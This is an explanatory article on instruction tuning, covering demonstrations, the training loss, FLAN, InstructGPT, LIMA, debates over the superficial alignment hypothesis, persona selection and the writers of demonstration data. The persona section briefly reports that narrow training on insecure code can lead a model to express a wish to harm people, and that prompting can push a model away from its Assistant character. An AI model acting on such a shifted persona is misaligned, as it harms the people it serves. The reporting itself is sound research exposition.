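# Demonstration data in instruction tuning and the diversity of assistant behaviour

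## What is instruction tuning, and what does a demonstration look like?

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is the stage of training at which a language model learns to respond to requests. The model trains on demonstrations, each of which pairs an instruction with a response, and learns to reproduce the responses. Instruction tuning is usually the first step in turning a model that predicts text into an assistant that answers questions, drafts letters and explains code.

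Hired contractors wrote many of the early responses in demonstration data, and other language models now write a large share. The contractor or model that writes a response determines its factual content, its length, its tone, and whether it takes a side on a disputed matter. Assistants tend to develop one standard way of being helpful. It is an open question how much of this comes from the training objective, from how developers collect demonstrations, and from the training that follows.

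### What a base model does with an instruction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In pretraining, developers adjust the model to improve its predictions on a huge body of web pages, books and code. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

A base model continues an instruction as it would any other text. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook *RLHF Book*, uses the example prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because such questions often appear in lists. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report a real example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They asked GPT-3 for a short story in French about a frog that travels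 through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 was OpenAI's 2020 base model, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). It returned three more story assignments, none of which mentioned a frog.

Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, described the same habit to Kahn (2022) in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 may reply with requests to explain climate change and the Big Bang to a six-year-old. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), he attributed this to GPT-3 guessing at a pattern as if the prompt were text on a random webpage.

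These continuations may be good by the standard of pretraining, which doesn't measure whether users get answers, but they don't help a user who wanted one. The base model may still be able to answer. In an example from Ouyang and colleagues, GPT-3 was asked what a certain list does in a piece of code and produced four multiple-choice options, but they report that it does answer the question about half the time.

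### One demonstration, with its markers

In an invented demonstration, the instruction is "Explain to a six-year-old how people got to the Moon." The response is "A very big rocket carried three people into space. Two of them landed on the Moon in a smaller ship, walked around, and then all three came home." Another competent writer might have asked first what the child already knows, or written ten lines with a joke in them, but the demonstration includes only the response its writer chose.

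Before training, software wraps the pair in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show which text is the user's and which is the assistant's. Templates differ between developers. One common template, derived from an early OpenAI format, arranges the text as three messages, each with an opening marker, a label, the content and a closing marker. The first message is labelled "system" and contains a line of standing instructions, such as "You are a helpful assistant". The second is labelled "user" and contains the request about the Moon. The third is labelled "assistant" and contains the two sentences about the rocket. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens.

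Developers train the model to predict only the two sentences about the rocket and the closing marker after them. They mask the system line and the request, which the model uses only as context. It therefore learns to write responses rather than users' questions. In longer conversations, some developers train on every assistant reply and others only on the last one.

The model learns to end its replies by training on the closing marker. The RLHF Book describes a small exercise in which the reader trains a base model of 1 billion parameters on No Robots, a set of human-written demonstrations. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed markers. After a few hundred training steps, it gives concise answers and ends them. When someone later uses such a model, the software sends it the conversation so far, ending with the label "assistant", and the model continues from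 there. It is still continuing text, but training has made a reply the most likely continuation after this label.

### The loss

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the same quantity as in pretraining: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated response. Write x for everything that stands before the response, y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the response, and p for the model's probabilities. Then

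L = −log p(y | x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

For each token in the demonstrated response, the model assigns a probability given the demonstrated tokens before it. The loss is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, with the sign changed. It is zero only if every probability is 1.

Suppose the instruction is "What is the capital of France?" and the demonstrated response has three tokens: "Paris", a full stop and the closing marker. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

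| Token | Probability before training | −log | Probability after training | −log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| full stop | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| closing marker | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| whole response | 0.012 | 4.42 | 0.84 | 0.18 |

Before training, "Paris" contributes most of the loss because the model assigns a higher probability to another question at that point. Each training step adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the total loss.

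The formula rewards the model only for imitating the demonstration. "It's Paris" would serve the user equally well, but the loss gives it no credit. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, making "Paris" more likely as an opening also lowers the combined probability of all other openings. Training therefore favours helpful responses only to the extent that helpful texts are chosen as demonstrations.

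Training fixes the probabilities, and a separate setting, the temperature, controls how the software samples from them. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If three ways of opening a reply have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, while a temperature of 2 flattens them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The same model can therefore look monotonous or varied depending on the temperature, so comparisons of how varied two models are have to take it into account.

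### Where instruction tuning comes in the training sequence

Training usually starts with pretraining, followed by instruction tuning, preference tuning, and then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes this sequence for a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives public access to the data and intermediate models from every stage of the successor family's training, so outsiders can see how much data each stage uses. For the 7-billion-parameter version that reasons at length before it answers, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists 6 trillion tokens in the main part of pretraining, about 2.3 million demonstrations written by two other models, and about 200,000 preference pairs used before reinforcement learning.

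Preference tuning uses judgements of which of two or more responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then adjust the assistant so that its responses score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model attempts a task such as a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. These later stages use comparisons and scores, whereas instruction tuning gives the model a finished text to copy.

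This order is conventional, but developers don't always follow it. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares models before and after these stages, includes Apertus 1.5, which went through reinforcement learning before DPO, and a line of Olmo 3 models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no demonstrations. The conversational version of Olmo 3 went through instruction tuning twice, because its developers started from the reasoning version's instruction-tuned model and trained it on a second set of about 2.2 million examples.

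### From rewritten tasks to an assistant

The method grew out of research on language tasks such as translation, summarising and judging the sentiment of a review. Researchers had commonly fine-tuned a model for one task at a time. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021) introduced Natural Instructions, a collection built from existing datasets produced by paid online workers. The paper claims to be the first to show that instructions help a model with tasks it was not trained on.

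The term "instruction tuning" comes from *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021). The team, at Google, took 62 public datasets and wrote ten templates for each, which turned a bare pair of sentences into a request such as "Please translate this sentence to French". They trained a 137-billion-parameter model on this mixture and called the result FLAN. To test FLAN on types of task it had not been trained on, they sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by task type and, for each test, left the tested dataset's whole cluster out of training. FLAN did better than GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw worked examples in the prompt.

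When Wei and colleagues trained a model without the instructions, using either bare inputs and outputs or inputs preceded only by the dataset's name, it performed substantially worse on new tasks, so practice on many tasks does not explain the whole gain. They also found that instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and suggest that learning about 40 tasks used up a small model's capacity. That result may be specific to this mixture of tasks, since developers now routinely instruction-tune much smaller models.

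A month later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) presented T0, which was trained in a similar way and often outperformed models many times its size. The paper also found that using many differently worded prompts was important to the result.

FLAN and T0 followed instructions, but they did not resemble assistants. Their tasks came from research datasets, which favour answers that a program can score. The idea of a general assistant came from a different source, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), in which Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed that an AI is aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful system makes a clear attempt at the task, concisely, and asks when it needs more information. An honest one gives accurate information and expresses the right amount of doubt. A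 harmless one avoids offence and declines to assist in dangerous acts, though Askell and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as harmful varies across people and cultures.

They first got such behaviour without further training. Two of the researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations, totalling 4,600 words, and placed them before the user's request. The model then responded like the assistant in the examples. It often avoided harmful behaviour too, although none of the conversations contained a refusal. Askell and colleagues doubted how much this method could achieve, because a model that imitates examples may never do better than them. They also compared imitation with learning from preferences by testing how well each kind of model distinguished better responses from worse ones. Preference learning did much better when quality came in degrees, as with summaries, but there was little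 difference when an answer was simply right or wrong.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT, announced in January 2022, joined demonstrations and preferences in one procedure, and Ouyang and colleagues describe it in three steps.

1. About 40 contractors wrote responses to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This set had about 13,000 training prompts, most of which the contractors had written themselves; some 1,400 came from OpenAI's customers. The responses were short, with a median of 18 tokens for contractors' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts.
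2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs from best to worst. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on the pairs.
3. On about 31,000 customer prompts, with no human responses attached, they adjusted the model from the first step by reinforcement learning so that its outputs scored well with the reward model. A penalty kept it from drifting far from where it started. In the final version they also mixed in some pretraining text, because performance on several public benchmarks had dropped.

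Contractors then compared outputs on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt with examples. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should be based on a supplied text (21% against 41%). It showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias.

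In the best-known result, contractors preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. That small model had gone through all three steps, so the result does not measure what demonstrations do alone. The model that stopped after the first step, training on demonstrations, also beat GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the carefully chosen prompt. It also beat GPT-3 models that the researchers had fine-tuned on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the result against the FLAN and T0 models partly to subject matter, since classification and question answering made up about 18% of what customers asked for, and open-ended writing and brainstorming about 57%. At 175 billion parameters, though, contractors preferred the outputs of the model trained with all three steps to those of the demonstration-only model about 73% of the time. On a separate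 test with provocative prompts, the demonstration-only model was the least toxic and also the least liked, possibly because its replies were very short or degenerate.

For the largest model, training on demonstrations took only about 0.13% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, and reinforcement learning took about 1.6%. Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike argue from these small amounts, in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to reach by prompting.

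## How can a few thousand examples make a model follow instructions it has never seen?

InstructGPT's demonstrations could not have covered everything people ask, yet the model also did well on requests from new customers. The usual explanation is that the base model could already write suitable answers. Predicting web pages, books and code well requires imitating many kinds of writer, such as a teacher setting questions, a forum member making a joke or an expert replying to a beginner. A bare instruction does little to make the expert's reply more likely than the others. Training on demonstrations makes it more likely, even on subjects they don't cover, because the expert's way of answering works across subjects.

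A rough model makes this step clearer. Suppose that the base model's probability for a response y to an instruction x is a weighted average over kinds of writer k:

p(y | x) = Σₖ w(k | x) · p(y | x, k)

Here w(k | x) is the weight on writer k once the model has read x, and p(y | x, k) is the probability that this writer would produce y. In an invented example, someone compiling a list of questions has a weight of 0.90, a joker 0.08 and a helpful expert 0.02. The list-maker would write a given demonstration with probability 0.001, the joker with 0.01 and the expert with 0.2. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the matching probability and rescales the results to sum to one. A single demonstration then raises the expert's weight from 0.02 to 0.70, and a second one like it raises the weight to 0.99, without changing what the expert knows.

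Real training adjusts billions of parameters in small steps, and nobody has found a distinct list of writers inside a model. The arithmetic only shows why a small amount of data could be enough. Whether it is enough in practice is an empirical question that researchers have debated since 2023.

### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference tuning. They took 400 from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an enlarged version of the Natural Instructions dataset. They wrote the answers for the remaining 200 themselves.

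The researchers used varied instructions but deliberately kept the responses similar. They used software to discard Stack Exchange answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, used the first person, or referred to other answers. In the answers they wrote themselves, they kept to one tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. These assistants are from April 2023 and long out of date. A more durable result is that LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model trained on the Alpaca dataset, 52,000 examples written by another model.

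The researchers also graded 50 responses themselves and rated half of them excellent and six as failures. For 43 of the 50 prompts, the training data contained an example in a somewhat related format, such as advice or a letter. They therefore also tested 20 prompts with no related example, and 45% of the responses were excellent while 20% failed. The sample is small, but it shows no collapse in quality on unfamiliar requests.

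To find out which properties of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on several datasets and had ChatGPT grade the results from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples from each source, Stack Exchange data gave better results than wikiHow data, whose prompts all ask how to do something, though Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two sites differ in other ways. Removing the quality and style filters on Stack Exchange answers lowered the score by half a point, and using up to sixteen times as much filtered data did not improve it.

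Adding a few well-chosen examples had large effects. LIMA's original training data contained no conversations of more than one turn. When the team added 30, the share of excellent replies in test conversations rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Six examples with prescribed layouts were enough for the model to write a marketing plan under given headings, although none of the examples was a marketing plan.

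Zhou and colleagues based their superficial alignment hypothesis on these results. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". "Alignment" here means little more than turning a base model into an assistant.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" reports that as training went on, the model became worse at predicting Stack Exchange answers it had not trained on, while ChatGPT gave the model's responses higher grades. The researchers therefore chose among versions of the model by hand. Improving the assistant is not simply a matter of fitting new human answers more closely.

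### Where the tuned model departs from the base model

If demonstrations mostly select among things the base model can already write, a tuned model and its base model should agree on most tokens. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the assistant version of Meta's Llama 2. They had the assistant respond to 1,000 prompts, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the response so far, then checked how highly it ranked the assistant's next token.

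The base model ranked the token Llama 2 Chat chose first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Llama 2 Chat had also gone through preference tuning, but two assistants with only instruction tuning showed a similar pattern. Where the models disagreed, the token usually concerned style, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember", the start of a numbered list, or an apology that opens a refusal. In an example about dog breeds, both models agreed on the answer, "Chihuahua". Disagreement was greatest in the first few tokens. After "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could supply the answer on its own.

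These percentages somewhat overstate the base model's ability, because at every position it continues text that the assistant has already begun well. Without that help, it might have answered the request with another question and never reached the later positions. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) compare this to chess, where a weak program may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but finding the right move in the other 5% can be very hard.

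Lin and colleagues make a better argument with an experiment that involved no training. They placed a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens before each request, much as Askell and colleagues had done with their 14 conversations. The prompt contained a description of a good assistant and three examples, whose answers restated the question, went through numbered points and ended with a friendly summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and clarity. With this prompt, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for the company's instruction-tuned version. The Llama 2 base model of the same size averaged 4.33, below the 4.47 of its tuned version.

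That Llama 2 model scored only 3.18 when the prompt contained plainly written examples and no description, so most of the prompt's benefit came from its description and the styling of its examples. Lin and colleagues say that models may still need training for mathematics and programming.

### Training without the instructions

In one experiment, Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter base models on LIMA's responses, which numbered 1,030 after conversations were added, and left the instructions blank. The models could learn what good responses look like but not which response belongs to which request. In other experiments they kept the instructions but trained on a single narrow task.

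The table shows how often each model beat a version of the same base model that had gone through ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA. A language model judged the comparisons, with a correction for length, and 50% would mean equal quality.

| Training data | Llama 2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 374 short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
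| 1,000 school mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on responses alone, without the instructions, came close to ordinary instruction tuning. To explain this, Hewitt and colleagues measured how often a model gives an instruction's own response a higher probability than a response to some other instruction. The Llama 2 base model did so 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned version. The base model already connects a request for tiramisu with a recipe for tiramisu, but it gives every direct response a lower probability than other continuations, such as a request for another recipe. Training on any good responses raises the probability of all direct responses together.

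The results for single tasks are harder to reconcile with the idea that training teaches a format. A model trained only on poems answered an ordinary question in ordinary prose. A model trained on mathematics problems explained how American states got their names, though its answers tended to end, like its training data, with a line of four hash signs and a number. Only the models trained on chess failed, replying to nearly everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues speculate that this may be because almost all games begin with one of a few moves.

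They even got a base model to follow instructions to some extent with three hand-written rules and no training. The first rule made the model more likely to stop as its response grew longer, the second penalised repetition, and the third changed the probabilities of 15 tokens. For example, it made "I" and "We" less likely, because the base model tended to begin mistaken refusals with those words. With these rules, the Llama 2 base model won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as after training on poems.

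All these results might partly reflect pretraining, because developers increasingly include instructions and responses in pretraining data, so a "base" model may already have had some instruction tuning. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama 2. They included OLMo because its developers had not intentionally added such data, and it behaved much like Llama 2. They also replaced the labels "user" and "assistant" in the chat template with the letters A and B, in case the words themselves were prompting the behaviour. The Llama 2 model trained on responses alone still won 41.8% of comparisons.

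Every single-task model remained far below 50%, so ordinary demonstrations clearly add something. But a base model seems to need very little change before it will answer requests at all.

### How superficial is the change?

The studies so far judged responses largely by preference, and many of the judges were language models. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tasks with checkable results instead: school mathematics, programming, questions that take several steps to answer, and instructions with verifiable requirements. They trained base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on growing numbers of examples, up to 10,000 or more where the data allowed. Performance P rose with the number of examples D according to a power law,

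P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant for each model and task. If b were 4, for example, doubling the data would multiply the score by about 1.19, and doubling it again would do the same. Gains shrink relative to the effort but do not stop after 1,000 examples. The pattern was less regular for instruction following than for the other tasks.

They also trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA version got 14.7% of new problems right, and the mathematics version got 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, given LIMA's judging prompt, rated the LIMA version's answers better 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's answers better 0.24% of the time.

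This casts doubt on part of the earlier evidence. A judge that favours wrong answers in a pleasant style will make style look sufficient. LIMA's main comparison used human judges, but Zhou and colleagues used ChatGPT to grade their tests of diversity, quality and quantity. Lin and colleagues and Hewitt and colleagues also relied mainly on model judges. GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate model on the multi-step questions, so the bias isn't universal.

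Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by type of error and found that 100 examples were enough to remove most formatting errors, while reasoning errors kept falling as they added data. They conclude that the superficial alignment hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. The separation is not quite that clean, because in mathematics the number of formatting errors also closely tracked the total number of mistakes (r² of 0.93, compared with 0.98 for reasoning errors).

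Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate superficial changes from deeper ones inside the model. A language model's layers condense the text so far into a list of numbers, h. A final layer, the matrix W, converts h into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They kept the base model's layers that produce h and retrained only the final one, so that the scores became (W + ΔW)h. They chose ΔW to bring the base model's token probabilities as close as possible to those of the finished assistant. They define whatever this adjustment recovers as superficial, because it can change the choice of words but not the processing that precedes it.

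Applied to Llama 2, the adjustment recovered an average of 58% of the finished assistant Llama 2 Chat's improvement on school mathematics and 78% of its improvement on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. It recovered all of the improvement on tests for toxic and harmful responses. In one problem, a customer buys three kinds of pastry by the dozen. The base model ignored the quantities and added up the prices. The adjusted model set out the steps as Llama 2 Chat did and correctly calculated the subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but gave the total as $894 instead of $694.

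These figures cover everything Meta did to the model after pretraining, including preference tuning, so they cannot show how much demonstrations alone contribute. Chen and colleagues also tested the Llama 2 base model after training it on LIMA's examples. Its score for harmful responses rose from 0.66 to 0.84, perhaps because only 13 of those examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests and the rest taught the model to answer whatever it was asked.

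Part of the quarrel is about words, since nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "superficial" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. Write T for the task, δ for the required score and θ for the parameters of a pretrained model. Then

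C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

A program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long. The hypothesis is then that, for many such difficult tasks, a short program is enough if it can use a pretrained model. The program might contain a prompt, a compressed set of demonstrations with code for training on them, or a small set of additional parameters. In each case, the researchers measure its length in bits.

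The three base models tested, from the Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 families, scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school mathematics with no adaptation. A program of only 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs did not improve on that substantially.

Other results partly support the critics. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes. After full post-training (instruction tuning and the stages that follow), programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference to SmolLM3 or to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. On this account, post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach performance that pretraining made possible. However, the developers of both models included training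 data for these tests in post-training, which may explain part of the effect.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond to the finding of Raghavendra and colleagues by making the required score part of the definition. A model may need little information to get close to a given score, but much more to gain the last few points. They also disagree with Chen and colleagues, arguing that superficial changes don't have to be in the final layer, and they find that retraining this layer produces programs that are neither short nor accurate.

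Their definition deliberately leaves open how short a program must be, or how high the score, for the change to count as superficial. Without such a threshold, no single result could refute the hypothesis. Their measurements are also upper limits, since there may always be a shorter program that nobody has found. Still, plotting performance against information is more useful than arguing over whether training is superficial.

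Together, these studies support the hypothesis for an assistant's manner and its readiness to answer, but not the stronger claim that a thousand examples are enough to teach difficult skills. This is consistent with practice, as Olmo 3's developers used millions of demonstrations, far more than a model would need to learn to reply politely.

### Selecting a character

Demonstrations may also select more than a format. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic argue that the base model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, figures in novels and fictional robots, and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They credit the general idea to earlier writers.

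Under their account, one can predict the effect of training on a demonstration with instruction x and response y by asking what sort of character would say y in response to x. Training should make the Assistant more like that character, even in situations unrelated to x. Training that changed only the format of responses would not have this effect. The most striking evidence is that training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside that task. For example, training on insecure code can lead a model to express a wish to harm people.

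Marks and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training had included no demonstrations of this. The model had apparently learned a fact about a character and applied it when responding as that character.

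Models also behave in odd ways that no developer would have rewarded, which suggests that they build the Assistant largely out of human characters. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Another Claude model, asked why humans crave sugar, referred to "our ancestors". Such remarks would be puzzling if an assistant were a program built from scratch to answer questions.

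Researchers have also looked for representations of characters inside the models. Tools that break a base model's internal activity into recognisable features usually still work after later training, which suggests that this training reuses what the base model had learned. Some features become active when a base model processes text about people being sarcastic or secretive, and strengthening the same features in an assistant makes it behave that way.

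*The Assistant Axis* (2026), from researchers in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes, links the default Assistant to a single direction in the space of a model's internal activity. This direction seems to reflect the types of character the Assistant draws on. Training has made the Assistant the default, but the model can still take on other characters. Its position along the direction is "somewhat fragile", since deliberate prompting can push it away from the Assistant and some ordinary conversations make it drift.

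The account would also make sense of Hewitt and colleagues' odd results. Someone who writes a poem when asked for one is, above all, someone who does what is asked, and would also give a recipe when asked. A reader can infer a good deal about a person from a thousand of their good answers, even without the questions, but almost nothing from a list of chess moves. However, this reading comes after the fact, and the account's general weakness is that one can think of a character to fit almost any behaviour. Marks and colleagues admit that it is often hard to decide whether a behaviour counts for or against their view, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains.

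The number of demonstrations is a poor guide to their influence, whether they select a format or a character. Thirty example conversations changed how LIMA handled all its conversations. Choices that its makers might have thought minor also shaped its general manner. When a parent asked how a bright six-year-old who found her classmates boring could make friends, LIMA's answer began by praising her intelligence, then gave a bulleted list of suggestions and ended with encouragement. Another good adviser might have asked what the girl had already tried, or told a story from experience, but the filter for Stack Exchange answers had removed those written in the first person.

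A habit is more likely to spread to all of a model's answers when it appears in responses to many kinds of instruction. The models trained on poems did not answer everything in verse, because all their poems were responses to requests for poems. A developer who gives every writer the same rules about length, openings and warnings makes the resulting habits appear across all kinds of instruction.

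## Who writes the demonstrations, and under what rules?

For most assistants, outsiders know almost nothing about the people who wrote the demonstrations. Four datasets are exceptions. OpenAI paid contractors to write for InstructGPT, the software company Databricks asked its own employees, and two open projects, OpenAssistant and Aya, relied on volunteers.

### Four groups of writers

OpenAI found its contractors, about 40 people, through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Ouyang and colleagues sent them an anonymous survey, and 19 replied. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and the rest came from seven other countries. Almost nine in ten had a university degree, though none had a doctorate.

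Databricks released its Dolly dataset in April 2023. More than 5,000 employees had written about 15,000 demonstrations within a few weeks, and the company ran a contest to encourage them. Databricks told them not to copy from any website except Wikipedia and not to use AI models to write. It published no survey of these writers, but people who work for one American software company probably have similar ideas of a useful answer.

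OpenAssistant was a project of LAION, a German non-profit. Anyone could sign up on its website to write prompts, answer them as an assistant would, or rate other people's messages. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, count more than 13,500 volunteers. They announced a survey on the project's Discord channel, and 270 people replied. The respondents were overwhelmingly male but varied widely in education and knowledge of AI.

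The research arm of the AI company Cohere led Aya, a project to collect demonstrations from fluent speakers of many languages. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,997 registered users in 119 countries.

| | InstructGPT | Dolly | OpenAssistant | Aya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | about 40 paid contractors | over 5,000 employees | over 13,500 volunteers | 2,997 registered volunteers |
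| Responses | about 13,000 for training | about 15,000 | 69,614 assistant messages | 204,114 |
| Source of personal details | 19 survey replies | none | 270 survey replies | registration forms |
| Men | 50% | unknown | 89.1% | 68.1% |
| Age | 74% under 35 | unknown | median 26 | over two-thirds aged 18 to 35 |
| Languages | about 96% English | English | 35, mainly English and Spanish | 65 |

These figures cover different groups. Aya's include everyone who registered, even people who may have written very little. The surveys cover only those who chose to reply, and Kilcher and colleagues expect that active contributors were more likely to do so. That bias may make the survey figures better reflect who wrote the OpenAssistant data, because a small number of very active volunteers wrote a large part of it. Wherever figures exist, the writers were mostly young.

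### Aya's volunteers

Aya's contributors had to be fluent in a language but did not need to know anything about AI. They signed up on a website that at first required a Discord account. The organisers later allowed Google accounts too, after finding that Discord was inaccessible or little used in some countries. They also made the site work on phones, which 46% of users relied on. India had the most registered users, with 346, while Afghanistan, Bulgaria, Kuwait and Tajikistan had one each.

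Although the contributors came from many countries, many languages had few of them. The median language had 15 contributors, and people were active for five days on average. In 12 languages, the five most active people wrote every example, and Zulu and Sindhi each had a single contributor. Volunteers wrote 14,597 examples in Malagasy but 79 in Kurdish, and the organisers dropped languages with fewer than 50 examples. English had the most contributors, 130, even though the organisers had asked people to concentrate on other languages. For 95 of them, English was a second language.

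With so few writers, one person's habits or mistakes can make up much of what a model learns about answering in a language. One volunteer misunderstood the format and made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Standard Arabic, using part of a text as the prompt and the next part as the response instead of asking a question.

*Aya Model* (2024) describes a model that the wider project trained for 101 languages. The model did better than two earlier multilingual models, mT0 and BLOOMZ, on most tests, while covering about twice as many languages. It is hard to tell how much the volunteers' examples contributed to these results, because the training data also included much larger translated and templated datasets. The volunteers also wrote enough in Wolof for the organisers to add it to the dataset, but Wolof was not among the model's 101 languages, and the developers left it out of training.

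### Choosing writers who agree with the researchers

Unlike the volunteer projects, OpenAI tested candidates before letting them write demonstrations. Candidates flagged texts that might arouse strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political ones, and ranked several model outputs for the same prompt. The researchers had done both tasks themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. Candidates also wrote responses to a few sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise offensive speech. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement and an average writing score of 6, but used their judgement to make the final choice.

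Customers' prompts sometimes touched on controversial subjects, so OpenAI had good reason to want contractors who would notice harmful responses. But a candidate could get a low agreement score through carelessness or a considered difference of opinion, and the test did not distinguish between them. A candidate who always ranked blunt answers above cautious ones might have failed because the researchers preferred caution.

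Ouyang and colleagues explain that, for legal reasons, they could not hire contractors by demographic criteria, so they used the question about cultural groups instead. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some other developers deliberately recruit from underrepresented groups.

It is uncertain how much variety the screening removed. OpenAI also hired a second set of workers from the same companies without testing them. These workers agreed with one another on 77.3% of rankings, slightly more than the 72.6% among screened contractors, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often. So there is no sign that screening produced a team unusually like-minded about rankings. However, the unscreened workers wrote no demonstrations. If they had, their answers might have differed more than their rankings did.

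### What the guidelines ask for

OpenAI's researchers wrote detailed instructions, revised them during the project, and answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room. They kept the team of contractors small partly to make this contact easier. They told contractors producing training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation of the models, truthfulness and harmlessness came first.

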